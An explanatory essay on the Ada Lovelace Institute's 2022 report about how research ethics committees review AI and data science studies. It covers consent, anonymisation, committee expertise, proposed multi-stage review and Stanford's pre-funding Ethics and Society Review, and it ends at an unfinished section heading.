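# Mylene Petermann and the reform of ethics review for AI and data science research

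## The report, its authors and how ethics committees work

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examines whether research ethics committees, which judge whether a proposed study may go ahead on ethical grounds, can cope with research in artificial intelligence and data science. Mylene Petermann, the report's first-named author, and four co-authors argue that most committees cannot in their present form. The committees exist to protect the people who take part in a study, they say, but much AI research uses data about people the researcher never meets and can affect many others.

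Ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, have vetted research since the 1960s. The volume and speed of AI research have made their fitness to review it a pressing question. Petermann and co-authors cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the number of AI papers on one open-access repository rose from 5,487 in 2015 to more than 34,000 in 2020, and that AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers rose from 1.3% in 2011 to 3.8% in 2019. Results also reach the public quickly. The first commercial products for generating images from text appeared less than a year after the early research in 2020 and 2021. The authors borrow the term "ethical debt" for assumptions that nobody examines during the research and that pass into products, where they are harder to correct.

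Petermann wrote the report at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute that works on the social effects of data and AI. For the launch event on 24 January 2023 (Partnership on AI, 2023), the institute listed Petermann under the University of Bristol, without a job title. No institute profile of Petermann or other publication by Petermann has been found.

The co-authors are Niccolo Tempini, a senior lecturer in data studies at the University of Exeter; Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, the founder of Kairoi, a consultancy on AI ethics and research governance; Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Exeter and the Turing Institute ran the project together. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, paid for it with a £100,000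 grant, and Exeter's repository entry for Petermann, Tempini and colleagues (2022) lists the Turing Institute as a second sponsor.

These organisations had close ties. The Nuffield Foundation had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with the Turing Institute and several other bodies. The research council had taken the Ada Lovelace Institute's advice on AI ethics since 2019 and, according to the institute, had chosen it by May 2022 as the partner for a new programme on responsible AI. The report is therefore an insiders' account of the British research system, and several of its recommendations are for that system's funders and policymakers.

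### How an ethics committee works

Researchers submit an application for ethics review before a study begins, typically while they are planning it or seeking a grant. Petermann and co-authors liken the application to testimony. The researchers describe the risks they consider significant, and the committee members assess that account, add any risks they see themselves and propose ways to reduce the risks. The review therefore covers only the risks that the applicants or the members foresee at this stage.

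Many committees use a checklist to decide how closely to review an application. An application goes to full review if the study involves children or another vulnerable group, collects especially sensitive data, or deceives its participants, as a researcher would by opening a fake account to study right-wing communities online. Otherwise it gets an expedited review, in which one or two members may approve it after looking at only some aspects, such as how the researchers will handle the data.

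The committee can approve the study, ask for changes or turn it down. It has considerable power within its remit, since many journals and conferences refuse papers that lack a required approval. But once it has approved a study, it has no duty to look again. Because the review happens only once, before the research starts, the committee is not in a position to notice a risk that appears halfway through. The authors think this suits AI work badly, because researchers often cannot know their results until they have processed the data or built the model.

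Their description is somewhat too sweeping for the United States, where federal rules require boards to re-examine studies that needed full review at least once a year. But that requirement generally ends once only data analysis remains, and analysis is most of the work in data science.

Some universities send every application to a single central committee, while others leave review to schools or departments and keep a central committee for policy and guidance. Exeter has 11 committees at college or discipline level, which report to a central committee that answers to the university's governing body. In Britain, the National Health Service also runs 85 committees of its own, and a health research project may need approval from one of them as well as from its university. A national body, the Health Research Authority, sets common procedures for the health service's committees. Committees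 in other fields, which review most AI research, have no such coordinator.

### Where the rules come from

Committees judge applications partly by law, such as data protection rules, and partly by moral principles that come from medicine. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners wrote ten principles for permissible medical experiments into their verdict. Under these principles, known as the Nuremberg Code, subjects must be competent to consent, must do so voluntarily, and must have enough information to understand what they are agreeing to. They may also withdraw. The researcher has to justify the risks, keep harm to a minimum and stop if injury or death becomes likely. The Code made no provision for people who cannot consent, such as young children, so later codes added arrangements such as legal guardianship.

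The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, when physicians wanted to regulate themselves before governments stepped in. The 1975 revision matters most for ethics committees because it made independent committees responsible for judging risk and benefit. Petermann and co-authors object that the Declaration never settles what counts as an acceptable risk, or even a predictable one, so each institution has to decide for itself. They follow its history only as far as 2008, but the association revised it again in 2013 and in October 2024, when it replaced the word "subjects" with "participants". The new word fits AI research no better, because a data subject, a person whose data researchers use, often without ever meeting them, may not know that there is anything to participate in.

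The Belmont Report of 1979 grew out of an American scandal. For 40 years the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute observed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men, 399 of whom had the disease and 201 of whom did not. The researchers deceived the men about the study and did not give them the cure after it became available in the 1940s. Congress responded to this and other cases by creating a national commission, which settled on three principles:

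- Respect for persons requires researchers to honour people's autonomy and obtain their informed consent.
- Beneficence requires the study design that promises the most benefit and the least harm, and rules out any study whose risks outweigh its benefits.
- Justice requires a fair choice of subjects and a fair spread of risks and benefits, without exploitation of vulnerable groups.

The US National Research Act of 1974 required a board's approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department. Human-subjects research intervenes with identifiable living people or collects information about them. In 1991 the Common Rule extended the requirement across 16 federal agencies, with exceptions that matter a great deal for AI. British committees began informally in the National Health Service around 1966 and gained formal status only in 1991. Review spread to other disciplines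 from the 1980s, and most British university committees date from after 2000.

The committees that now receive AI proposals are fairly young, but they work with ideas from the clinic. All these codes presuppose a researcher and a subject who have some direct contact. Consent, withdrawal and a duty to stop when things go wrong make obvious sense between a doctor and a patient, but are much harder to apply when the research consists of downloading a few million photographs.

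### Three kinds of ethical risk

Petermann and co-authors distinguish three things that people often group together as research ethics. Harm in the research process affects the people being studied, for instance through a lack of consent or a breach of privacy. Research integrity concerns whether the work is honest, transparent, robust and replicable. Broader societal impact covers the effects of research, including its misuse, on the environment and on people who did not take part.

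The authors' list of controversial AI research that passed ethics review includes a project whose makers claimed that their image-recognition software could identify homosexuality. The project raises three separate questions, one about the research process (whether the people in the pictures had agreed to this use), one about integrity (whether the software detects sexual orientation or some other feature of the pictures), and one about societal impact (what a hostile government might do with such a tool). The concern about societal impact would be just as serious if everyone in the pictures had signed a consent form.

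Ethics committees deal almost entirely with the research process. They may check an applicant for conflicts of interest, and some hear complaints about misconduct after publication, but they mostly leave research integrity to peer reviewers, whistleblowers and other scientists who try to reproduce the results. Societal impact is outside their usual remit. Concern for it developed separately, under the name of responsible research and innovation, and owes something to a 1990s programme on the ethical, legal and societal implications of genomics. The authors want committees to consider societal impact too.

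Ethics committees have two stated purposes, to protect participants and to promote research that is valuable to society. When they assess a study, they may weigh its benefit to society against the risk to participants. But they do not count risks to society in the same way, so a danger to millions of outsiders does not count against a study even though a benefit to them can help justify it. This imbalance seems a better argument for the authors' position than anything specific to AI, but it applies equally to chemistry or economics, so it also proves more than they set out to prove.

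Some controversies over AI fall within the existing remit of ethics committees. Kherroubi Garcia (2023), in a summary of the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, mentions a non-profit healthcare provider that had its mental health supporters use a language model to help write replies to users. The founder claimed that the experiment was exempt from informed consent. This is a traditional dispute about consent, which Kherroubi Garcia counts among the questions that ethics committees are best equipped to handle. The difficulty in such a case is getting a committee to review the project at all.

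### The evidence and its limits

The authors relied on a literature review, workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and eight interviews with experts. Four British organisations presented their review procedures at the workshops, and the report describes those of Exeter, the Turing Institute and the SAIL Databank, a Welsh repository of anonymised personal records. The team also wrote six mock research proposals for a workshop, and the Ada Lovelace Institute later published them as training material.

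Petermann and co-authors derive six challenges and eight recommendations from this evidence. Workshops and interviews are a sensible way to find out what troubles reviewers, but they cannot show how often committees approve AI projects that go on to cause harm, and the authors offer no estimate. They usually attribute opinions to "some", "several" or "many" participants without a count, so a reader cannot tell a majority view from that of three or four people. *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a page by the research council's parent body, UKRI, gave June 2022 as the planned release date. The report came out on 13 December, 19 months after the workshops and about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, so the participants were describing their work before chatbots of that kind were in general use.

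The authors acknowledge two limitations. First, little independent literature exists on how corporate ethics committees work, and much of the available literature comes from the companies themselves. Interviews and workshops added some detail, but the authors had no good way to check it, and they ask readers to keep that in mind when reading the passages on industry. Second, they studied review processes only in the UK, Europe and the United States. That scope fits poorly with their proposal for international principles that would give proper weight to regions neglected by earlier codes.

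The report uses Exeter and the Turing Institute as examples, and both employ some of its authors. The authors do not list this as a limitation, though it deserves some weight. The description of Exeter is fairly candid about weaknesses, including a shortage of specialist knowledge about AI. The Turing Institute was still working on its new procedure when the report was written, so that example describes a plan and has no results.

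Some people also had more than one role in the report. Its three named reviewers were Will Hawkins, Edward Dove and Gabrielle Samuel. Hawkins and Dove are also on the list of workshop participants and interviewees, as is Brent Mittelstadt, whose comparison of medical and AI ethics takes up a good part of one chapter. Dove and Samuel wrote some of the studies on which the authors rely most. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field, and the authors print the names. But where the literature and the workshops agree, it may be partly because the same person contributed to both.

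## Deciding which AI projects need review, who reviews them and by what principles

### Which projects need review

Researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval to interview 20 people about their sexuality, but they may not need it to analyse 20,000 dating profiles. Many committees waive or reduce review when the data is public, when someone else has already collected it, or when it no longer contains names and other identifying details. Petermann and co-authors object that much AI research uses these kinds of data, so projects with serious privacy problems may never reach a committee.

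The exemptions made sense for older methods. Metcalf points out in *The study has been approved by the IRB* (2017), a post for a research project on data ethics, that nobody needs supervision to study anonymous census tables, but a psychologist who deceives people about a sensitive trait probably does. McKay, Williams and colleagues (2023) reason similarly about health records in *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases*. Britain, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands let databases share de-identified records with little or no ethics review, because removing identities reduces the risk to privacy, and protecting individuals is a core purpose of review.

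But removing names may not make a dataset anonymous. It may still contain each person's date of birth, sex and postcode, and anyone with a second dataset that links those details to names can match the two. McKay and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Latanya Sweeney on this problem, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. Some committees still require no review if researchers anonymise the data after collecting it, so no independent expert checks whether people could still be identified.

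Researchers disagree about how far anonymisation resolves ethical concerns. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021), in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health Research*, interviewed 18 people who used AI to study population health in Britain and Canada, 16 of whom worked at least partly with existing datasets. One had no serious ethical concerns, "mainly because the data I used is anonymised". Another said it was quite easy to identify people in de-identified data. Anonymisation also cannot prevent harms that don't depend on identifying anyone. McKay and colleagues give the example of an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need, and so wrongly rated Black patients as lower-risk because less money had been spent on them.

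The best-known case is Wang and Kosinski's 2018 study, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, which inferred sexual orientation from photos on an American dating site. According to *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, a 2017 report by the Californian broadcaster KQED, they reduced 130,741 public photos to 35,326 usable ones of 14,776 people, all of them white. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the software picked the gay man 81% of the time. In the same test with women, it was right 71% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

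The software would make many more mistakes outside such matched pairs, since most people are straight. In an author note, Kosinski and Wang give the example of a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Even with five photos of each man, 53 of the 100 men the software ranked as most likely to be gay would be straight. Kosinski and Wang defend the study as a warning about tools that companies and governments already had. Metcalf observes that their critics agree that using such a tool would be terrible, but dispute that this justifies building one.

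Petermann and co-authors write that the photos came from the internet, so the project was not human-subjects research and "therefore passed ethics review". Their source, Metcalf, is more cautious, saying that nobody can know the board's reasons unless Stanford releases the application, but that the board probably saw no new data that put individual subjects at risk. The approval itself is better established. Inside Higher Ed reported that the American Psychological Association, which owns the journal, delayed the accepted paper over copyright in the photos and the board's assessment. According to KQED, the association then examined documents from the researchers to substantiate the board's vetting, and cleared the paper. The board may also have been approving the part of the study that tested human judges, which is much closer to ordinary human-subjects research.

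The case still supports the authors' wider complaint. Metcalf notes that US rules forbid boards from considering consequences for people outside a study, so even a more careful board could not have refused this study on those grounds. Widening the boards' remit in the United States would therefore require changing federal rules as well as committees' habits.

The same study shows why data labellers may fall outside review. Labellers tag images or text for a dataset, or judge a model's output. Wang and Kosinski hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some checked the ethnicity and gender of the faces, and others guessed sexual orientation so that the researchers could compare people with the software. The guessers look like research participants because the researchers were measuring their performance, while the checkers look more like staff. Participants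 in the workshops held by Petermann and co-authors said it was unclear whether committees count labellers as human subjects, although labellers risk non-payment and unreasonable deadlines.

Petermann and co-authors want national research bodies to turn some universities' policies on labellers into practical guidance, and want these workers to have the same protections as people in other legally defined jobs. Much of this is a matter for employment law. A committee that assesses proposals is poorly placed to enforce a wage, though it could at least ask what a project will pay its labellers.

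Review is patchy even when research plainly involves human participants. *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023) found that, among such papers at two large AI conferences, 54% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 reported an independent ethics review, compared with 10% at AAAI from 2021 to 2023. Some of the others may have had a review and not mentioned it, but these reporting rates are still low for a safeguard that medical journals treat as routine.

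Petermann and co-authors concede that full scrutiny of every project would be too burdensome. They suggest a short screening to decide which projects need fuller review. Researchers could either complete a self-assessment of risk, as the UK Statistics Authority asks them to, or consult the committee, which would list the ethical issues or confirm that there were no substantial ones.

*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that the University of Oxford held in March 2024 while reviewing its own procedures. Some of the researchers and committee members who took part worried that committees would class every project that uses AI as high-risk. They contrasted a new diagnostic tool, which may deserve a full review, with a project that uses AI to turn its findings into art. The workshop recommended setting criteria for high-risk and low-risk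 AI research and revising them regularly as the technology changes. Such criteria seem a better test than whether a project uses AI, but they still have to be written.

### Who reviews them

Most committee members are unpaid and fit the work around other duties. Several workshop participants told Petermann and co-authors that reviewers lack the time to consider the full range of ethical issues. Some called the job "thankless". The few people with relevant expertise risk being overloaded.

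Reviewing an AI project takes both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field where the system will be used. To assess a model that reads chest scans, a committee needs someone who understands how researchers trained it and someone who knows what a doctor would do with the result. American rules require committees to have at least five members from varied professions, including one from outside the institution. In Britain, the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, recommends at least seven members from several disciplines. But workshop participants said that committees within a single department often have no members from other disciplines and no lay members (people from outside the profession under review).

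Committees also reach different verdicts on similar projects. Petermann and co-authors cite a 2011 survey of research on American boards, in which some boards approved a project without restrictions while others demanded substantial changes to a similar one or rejected it outright. Members also disagree about whether researchers need consent to use social media posts, partly because some have more experience of such cases. Differences in local law or circumstances can justify only some of this variation.

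Much of that evidence predates the AI boom and concerns committees in general, as the authors acknowledge. Their claim that committees lack AI expertise is more specific, and later work supports it. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found American boards under-prepared to review plans for sharing and managing data in AI health research, and others that found that South African committee members had an uneven grasp of the rules on health data. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) reports that committee members in Europe and elsewhere doubt their own ability to handle these questions.

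Petermann and co-authors want committees to recruit from the social sciences, the humanities and other fields, and to include people with experiential expertise, meaning knowledge gained from lived experience, such as belonging to a group that a technology affects. They add that such members need real influence over decisions as well as a seat. They also suggest including members of an institution's legal, communications or marketing teams. This suggestion is odd because they report that researchers already think committees care too much about reputation, and marketing staff are unlikely to change that.

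Their main example of public membership is the SAIL Databank in Wales, which in 2022 held more than 30 billion records from about 400 data providers. An independent panel decides on most requests to use them. It includes members of the public and representatives of Public Health Wales, the Welsh government and the British Medical Association. The panel asks whether a project would add to knowledge, whether it would improve health, wellbeing or public services, and whether its results might identify individuals or small groups.

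SAIL has other safeguards besides the panel. An NHS organisation replaces each person's identity with a code, while the content of the records goes to SAIL separately. Approved researchers work in a secure virtual environment, and staff check any results before the researchers can take them out. Because of these controls, the public members can focus more on a project's purpose. An ordinary ethics committee has no such control over a dataset on an applicant's own computer. The authors do not say how often the public members have changed a decision.

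Exeter offers a model for combining local knowledge with common standards. Its 11 local committees and one central committee share a framework and can refer projects to one another. The university revised the framework in 2019 and 2020 with researchers from all disciplines. The framework also allows for a specialist advisory group on AI, but the university had not settled how to make the group both expert and independent, since the best-qualified reviewers of an AI project may well be the applicant's close colleagues.

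Oxford has since chosen a similar course. Kerasidou and colleagues report that its central committee is setting up a panel of AI specialists from several disciplines to advise its subcommittees, along with a register of AI studies to help staff follow outcomes and spot recurring problems. Such a register could eventually show whether similar projects get similar verdicts, which workshops cannot do.

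Petermann and co-authors also propose training hubs, where an institution would collect guidance, contact details for outside experts, and past applications with the decisions on them. Reviewers could consult the past cases as precedents. This should make decisions more consistent, though not necessarily better, since the authors believe committees have approved several projects they should have questioned.

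A hub could also list datasets that researchers should not use. Duke University withdrew a collection of videos recorded on its campus because of ethical concerns, yet computer vision researchers went on using it in papers. A list would be easy to make and would cover known cases like this one. For other datasets, the authors favour datasheets, which record how the data was collected, whom to contact and what ethical problems it may raise.

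Aucouturier and Grinbaum have tried out this kind of training with committee members in France and South Africa. Their three-hour session includes a lecture, an eight-part checklist and mock reviews of three health projects. One project uses an AI model to predict how viruses will mutate, to help design drugs, and trainees have to notice that someone could misuse the model to make a weapon. The trainers warn participants not to just tick boxes, and ask them to pick out the most serious problems. Participants responded well to the detailed checklist, but their feedback doesn't measure whether they now make better decisions.

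Nearly all these remedies cost money. Petermann and co-authors say the government should earmark research funds for committees, and that members of the public and outside experts should get fair pay. They do not give a figure, so it is hard to judge how much of the programme a university could afford. A committee that took on more projects with the same unpaid members might do its existing work worse.

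### By what principles they judge

When researchers never meet the data subjects, consent may be missing from the start or may not cover later uses. Petermann and co-authors mention Flickr Faces HQ, a public dataset of 70,000 faces from a photo-sharing site. The pictures are licensed for reuse, but the photographer normally grants the licence and may not be the person in the picture. Even people who consented to one study may not know about the next, and researchers who reuse the data often have no practical way to ask them.

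Workshop participants discussed asking for consent at several stages, but doubted that this was practical for very large datasets. They also asked whether consent means much when people cannot understand how others may later use their data. Their main worry was that committees give consent too much weight and neglect wider ethical questions. If they are right, stricter consent rules would make the imbalance worse, which complicates the paper's case.

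The traditional way to protect privacy is to safeguard sensitive information, but AI can infer such information from material that does not look sensitive. Facebook built a system to detect suicidal intent in users' posts, and could pass its findings to the police so they would check on the person. The system in effect produced health information without the rules that bind a mental health professional. Publishing research data makes results easier for other scientists to check, but it adds to the privacy problem because anyone else can use the data too.

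Weighing risk against benefit is hard when the researcher cannot identify the data subjects, let alone ask what they fear, and harder still when the risk falls on other people. Metcalf argues that in traditional research, scientists study individuals and the results may affect a population, whereas machine learning uses patterns in a population to act on individuals later. The face study added little risk for the people on the dating site, who had already made their orientation public. The greater danger was to people who had never used the site.

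Petermann and co-authors propose a "Belmont 2.0", a new set of principles for AI and data science named after the American Belmont Report of 1979. They want Britain to press for an international effort, led by a body such as the OECD, to set a minimum global standard that leaves room for local circumstances. National bodies would then turn the principles into guidance and training on consent, bias, privacy and effects on society.

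Brent Mittelstadt, as the authors summarise him, objects that a statement of principles cannot give AI developers the shared aims and institutions that make medical ethics work. Doctors share the aim of helping patients, and in some countries they have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put patients' interests first. Professional bodies turn doctors' principles into practice and hold them to account. AI developers come from many disciplines and industries and may pursue speed, novelty or profit.

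Mittelstadt's objection is strongest against codes that developers are supposed to apply to themselves. Ethics committees partly substitute for professional conscience, because they can refuse approval whatever the applicant's motives. The original Belmont Report also covered behavioural research, where not all researchers owe anyone a doctor's duties, and federal rules gave boards the power to insist on review. A Belmont 2.0 could work in the same way, but only for researchers who have to seek approval. Without that requirement, the objection would apply fully to its principles.

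The Oxford workshop casts doubt on the need for new principles. According to Kerasidou and colleagues, participants generally agreed that respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoidance of harm, justice and social value remain central to AI research. They discussed whether opaque systems leave nobody responsible for the results, but some argued that researchers accept that responsibility when they choose to use AI. The group concluded that committees need more flexible procedures and better advice. The evidence is a half-day meeting at one university, and everyone who wrote the article took part in it, so it is no stronger than the workshops behind *Looking before we leap*. The two groups may also disagree less than they seem to, because a committee can keep respect for persons as a principle and still not know what it requires for 70,000 photographs.

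Ethics committees seem to need help applying principles more than they need additional principles. Several bodies have already issued common principles that cover some of the issues. Shaw and colleagues note that the World Health Organization endorsed six for AI in health in 2021. The Association of Internet Researchers has voluntary guidelines that cover data scraped from websites. The European Union's ethics appraisal scheme lists concerns about AI for reviewers, but Aucouturier and Grinbaum say it does not explain how to evaluate an applicant's answers. They also find the broader European guidance too general and complex to apply directly to a project. Kerasidou and colleagues likewise say that most guidelines concern the development and use of AI systems and do not address research ethics.

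### When several committees review one project

A project with partners in several places may need approval from a committee in each. Most biomedical guidelines recommend local approval because local committees know local law. This suits a clinical trial, whose patients attend particular hospitals, but it suits a scraped dataset much less well because the researchers may not know where the data subjects live. Petermann and co-authors warn that the partners may have to make several applications and then reconcile conflicting answers.

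Partnerships with companies bring further complications because public and private partners may have different standards, and they have to agree on who owns the findings, who benefits and how to share the data. Public support can suffer if they handle this badly. When the NHS in England planned a central database of patient records that commercial partners could also use, critics objected that it had not properly alerted patients. Many patients opted out, and the government postponed the plan. The authors want the UK Research Integrity Office, a national advisory body, to develop common guidance for such partnerships.

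If every partner accepted a single committee's approval, reviews would no longer be duplicated, but researchers could choose the most lenient committee. Shaw and colleagues describe "ethics dumping", in which researchers from rich countries take contentious projects to committees in poorer ones to get them approved. They say nobody has yet documented it systematically in AI health research, but they consider the risk high. Some local rules guard against outside exploitation. Kenya, for example, requires internationally funded projects to have a local principal investigator who is accountable for the data. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest working out which parts of review could follow a global standard and which should stay local. This is more complicated than a single approval, but it keeps the protections that local review is meant to provide.

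### Data access committees as an alternative

McKay and colleagues doubt that ethics committees will be reformed soon, and propose that data access committees, which decide who may use a research database, take on some of the review. Requests for de-identified medical data already go to these committees, including requests that ethics committees would exempt from review. Their members usually understand data sharing, and some already restrict or flag culturally or politically controversial uses. SAIL's panel, the best example of public membership in *Looking before we leap*, does much the same job, so it also supports this rival proposal.

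Data access committees have weaknesses of their own. Some consist of one or two people, such as the lead scientist and a junior colleague, who may have a conflict of interest. Many lack ethical expertise and could miss harms to whole communities. McKay and colleagues propose adding professional ethicists and members of the public, and giving the public members an equal vote to avoid tokenism. For the smallest committees, they suggest shared support through funders or proof of an independent ethics review before the application, though the second option relies on the kind of review whose gaps the proposal was meant to fill.

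The proposal is also limited to data with controlled access. McKay and colleagues make a persuasive case for medical databases, because a committee can withhold the records until it is satisfied. Researchers don't have to apply for photographs that are already on the open web, so a committee can't withhold them in the same way.

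## Judging effects on society from design to publication and after

Even a committee that receives the right projects and has the right members must judge most projects before the research begins, when much is undecided. Petermann and co-authors call this their fifth challenge. In response, their first two recommendations are that researchers write an impact statement describing the good and bad effects their work may have on society, and that committees review high-risk projects at several stages.

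### What a single early review misses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's six mock proposals show how awkward the timing of review can be. In one, researchers want volunteers to install an app that records how social media platforms treat them. The app is nearly finished when they apply, too late for the committee to influence its design, but they have not chosen a method of analysis and hope the committee will advise them. Another team wants to generate artificial data on iodide in seawater, but is still negotiating the contract for some of the real data it needs. The other four proposals concern misinformation about an industrial chemical that people take as a medicine, a robotic hand controlled by muscle signals, a game that reads autistic players' emotions, and software that links tattoos to gangs.

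Bias is hard to catch early because it can enter at many points. The data may leave some groups out or reflect past discrimination, the labels may be crude, and people may use a sound model unfairly. A committee can ask at the start how researchers will choose their sample, but nobody knows a model's error rates until it exists. Petermann and co-authors cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who needed working systems to discover that popular facial recognition software performed much worse on women and people with darker skin.

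Researchers also inherit bias from one another. Tiny Images, a dataset MIT researchers created in 2006, contained racist and sexist labels that went unchallenged for more than a decade, while other researchers trained models on it. A committee reviewing any one of those projects would have seen an ordinary, widely used dataset.

The risk of misuse depends partly on what the researchers find and what they release. For example, they cannot tell whether a synthetic dataset is safe to publish until they have generated it.

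Environmental impact is a different problem because researchers can often estimate in advance how much computing they will need. A committee could therefore ask about it in a single early review, but most do not. They have no framework for deciding whether a project's aims justify the energy use, and many members may be unable to tell whether a more efficient method exists. Extra stages of review would not provide that framework or expertise.

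### The proposed stages

Under the authors' multi-stage review, researchers assess their own project's risk level and write the impact statement at the design stage. The statement covers the benefits and harms they expect, possible misuse, and limits on the findings, such as an assumption that holds only in one region. The authors want researchers to be trained in this before they can receive funding or ethics approval.

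The committee then carries out its usual review during development, perhaps with help from a specialised data ethics panel. If "development" means a stage after data collection, this review would come later than it does now. Elsewhere the authors suggest a review at the point of data collection, which seems safer.

Before publication, researchers on a high-risk project review their impact statement in light of their results. They consider whether the risks have changed and whether to release a dataset or code that could cause harm. Committee members act mainly as advisers at this stage and may put the researchers in touch with specialists.

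Two or three years after publication, the committee reviews a group of projects that raised significant ethical questions. It looks at how the press received them, who has cited them and whether the expected effects occurred. This review comes too late to recall a dataset, but it could show committees which of their predictions were accurate, something they currently have little means of learning.

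The researchers and the committee would agree on milestones for each project that would trigger an extra review between these stages, such as a grant application, a change of roles or the arrival of a new partner. The committee would also name someone for researchers to contact if their aims or methods changed. Some of the extra reviews could be informal discussions with colleagues or outside experts. The amount of scrutiny would depend on the project's risk, the researchers' training and whether a partner's committee was already reviewing the work.

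### A worked example: identifying gang members from tattoos

In the mock proposal on tattoos, a team wants to train a model to recognise the tattoos of London gangs. Police could use it to trace suspects' connections, and prisons could use it to keep rival gangs apart. The team would train it on 1.3 million photographs that police and prison officers took during arrests, surveillance and interviews with new prisoners. The officers also recorded which of more than 83 gangs, if any, they believed each person belonged to.

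A narrow review could easily pass this project. The police collected the photographs lawfully, the dataset already exists and contains no names, and the team has removed pictures of faces. All the training would take place on police laptops. The applicants describe the data as non-personal, but a code links all of each person's photographs, including any that show a tattoo changing over the years, and a person's combination of tattoos may be distinctive enough to identify them.

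At the design stage, the impact statement would have to consider future suspects and prisoners as well as the people in the database. The applicants recognise the main dangers. A false match could lead to a harsher sentence, and a missed match could put a prisoner among rivals. Their main remedy is to warn, with every prediction, that the model is "not 100% accurate".

A calculation with invented figures shows how little that warning would convey. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people are gang members, and that the model classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly. It would flag 45 members and 95 of the 950 non-members. About two-thirds of the 140 people flagged would therefore not be gang members, even though the model is 90% accurate. An impact statement that included this calculation would give the committee something specific to discuss.

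In its own review, the committee would ask about the labels and whether anyone had told the people in the photographs about this use. The applicants admit they cannot check the officers' judgements, but they hope live trials will show whether predictions match the "actual affiliation" of new prisoners and suspects. They do not explain who would establish this. If the same officers did, the trials would only measure how well the model reproduced their opinions, including any racial bias. The committee could insist that someone independent check a sample of the labels first.

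The live trials would be a good reason for another review, because predictions could begin to affect real people. So would the team's idea of later predicting each person's role in a gang, once the police add criminal charges to the database.

Before publication, the committee could ask for error rates by ethnic group and for results on ambiguous designs, such as barbed wire. It could also question whether the team should release the model. Two or three years later, it would ask whether officers were treating predictions as proof, whether prisons had become better at keeping rivals apart, and whether other agencies had started using the system.

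The example also shows a weakness in the procedure, which relies at first on the researchers' own assessment of risk. This team thinks it is merely speeding up a lawful task with non-personal data. If the self-assessment form covered only names, faces and consent, the team might well rate the project low-risk, and the later stages would never happen.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried something like the first stage on real projects. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they created to work alongside the university's ordinary ethics committee. Researchers who want a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI must describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also give general principles for reducing those risks and explain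 how their design follows those principles. The team added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics with different backgrounds then read each one, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying cases. The institute does not release the money until the process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

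In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the seed projects, panel members raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

One of these projects aimed to measure stress at work without invasive equipment. The panel asked how the design would address the risk that oppressive employers or governments would use the technology for surveillance. The researchers promised to explain in all their papers why the design's privacy features matter, and the panel accepted this. The promise may influence other researchers, but it would do little to restrain an employer who bought a later version.

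Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the seed projects, and 23 of the 35 replied. Of these, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to submit to it again, though 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to. In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change, and one of them had reconsidered the project's main research question to put privacy first. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later.

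Such self-reports cannot show whether the projects became less harmful, or what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few people applied for the grants because of the review. Researchers may also like the process because it benefits them, even if it does not make others safer. In the survey, 73% agreed that it made public criticism of their project less likely.

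The programme has lasted. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals and worked with more than 250 researchers. Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The institute's call for 2025 seed grants still listed the review's recommendations among the selection criteria.

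The letter also gives a good example of the review's influence. Examples on the form helped a team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realise that someone could use its tool to develop poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned for more advice. The review then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

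This is good evidence that a university can keep such a review going and that some researchers take it seriously, but it does not measure how much harm the review has prevented. Bernstein and colleagues intended to revisit projects through annual grant reports, but the 2024 letter describes only the review before funding.

Stanford is not unusual in this. Britain's national committee on research integrity, UK CORI, found in its *Review of annual statements on research integrity 2025* (2025) that institutions mostly list their activities and seldom evaluate the effects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) similarly notes that earlier studies did not examine whether ethics reviews at AI conferences shape research.

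### The Turing Institute's plan for continuous review

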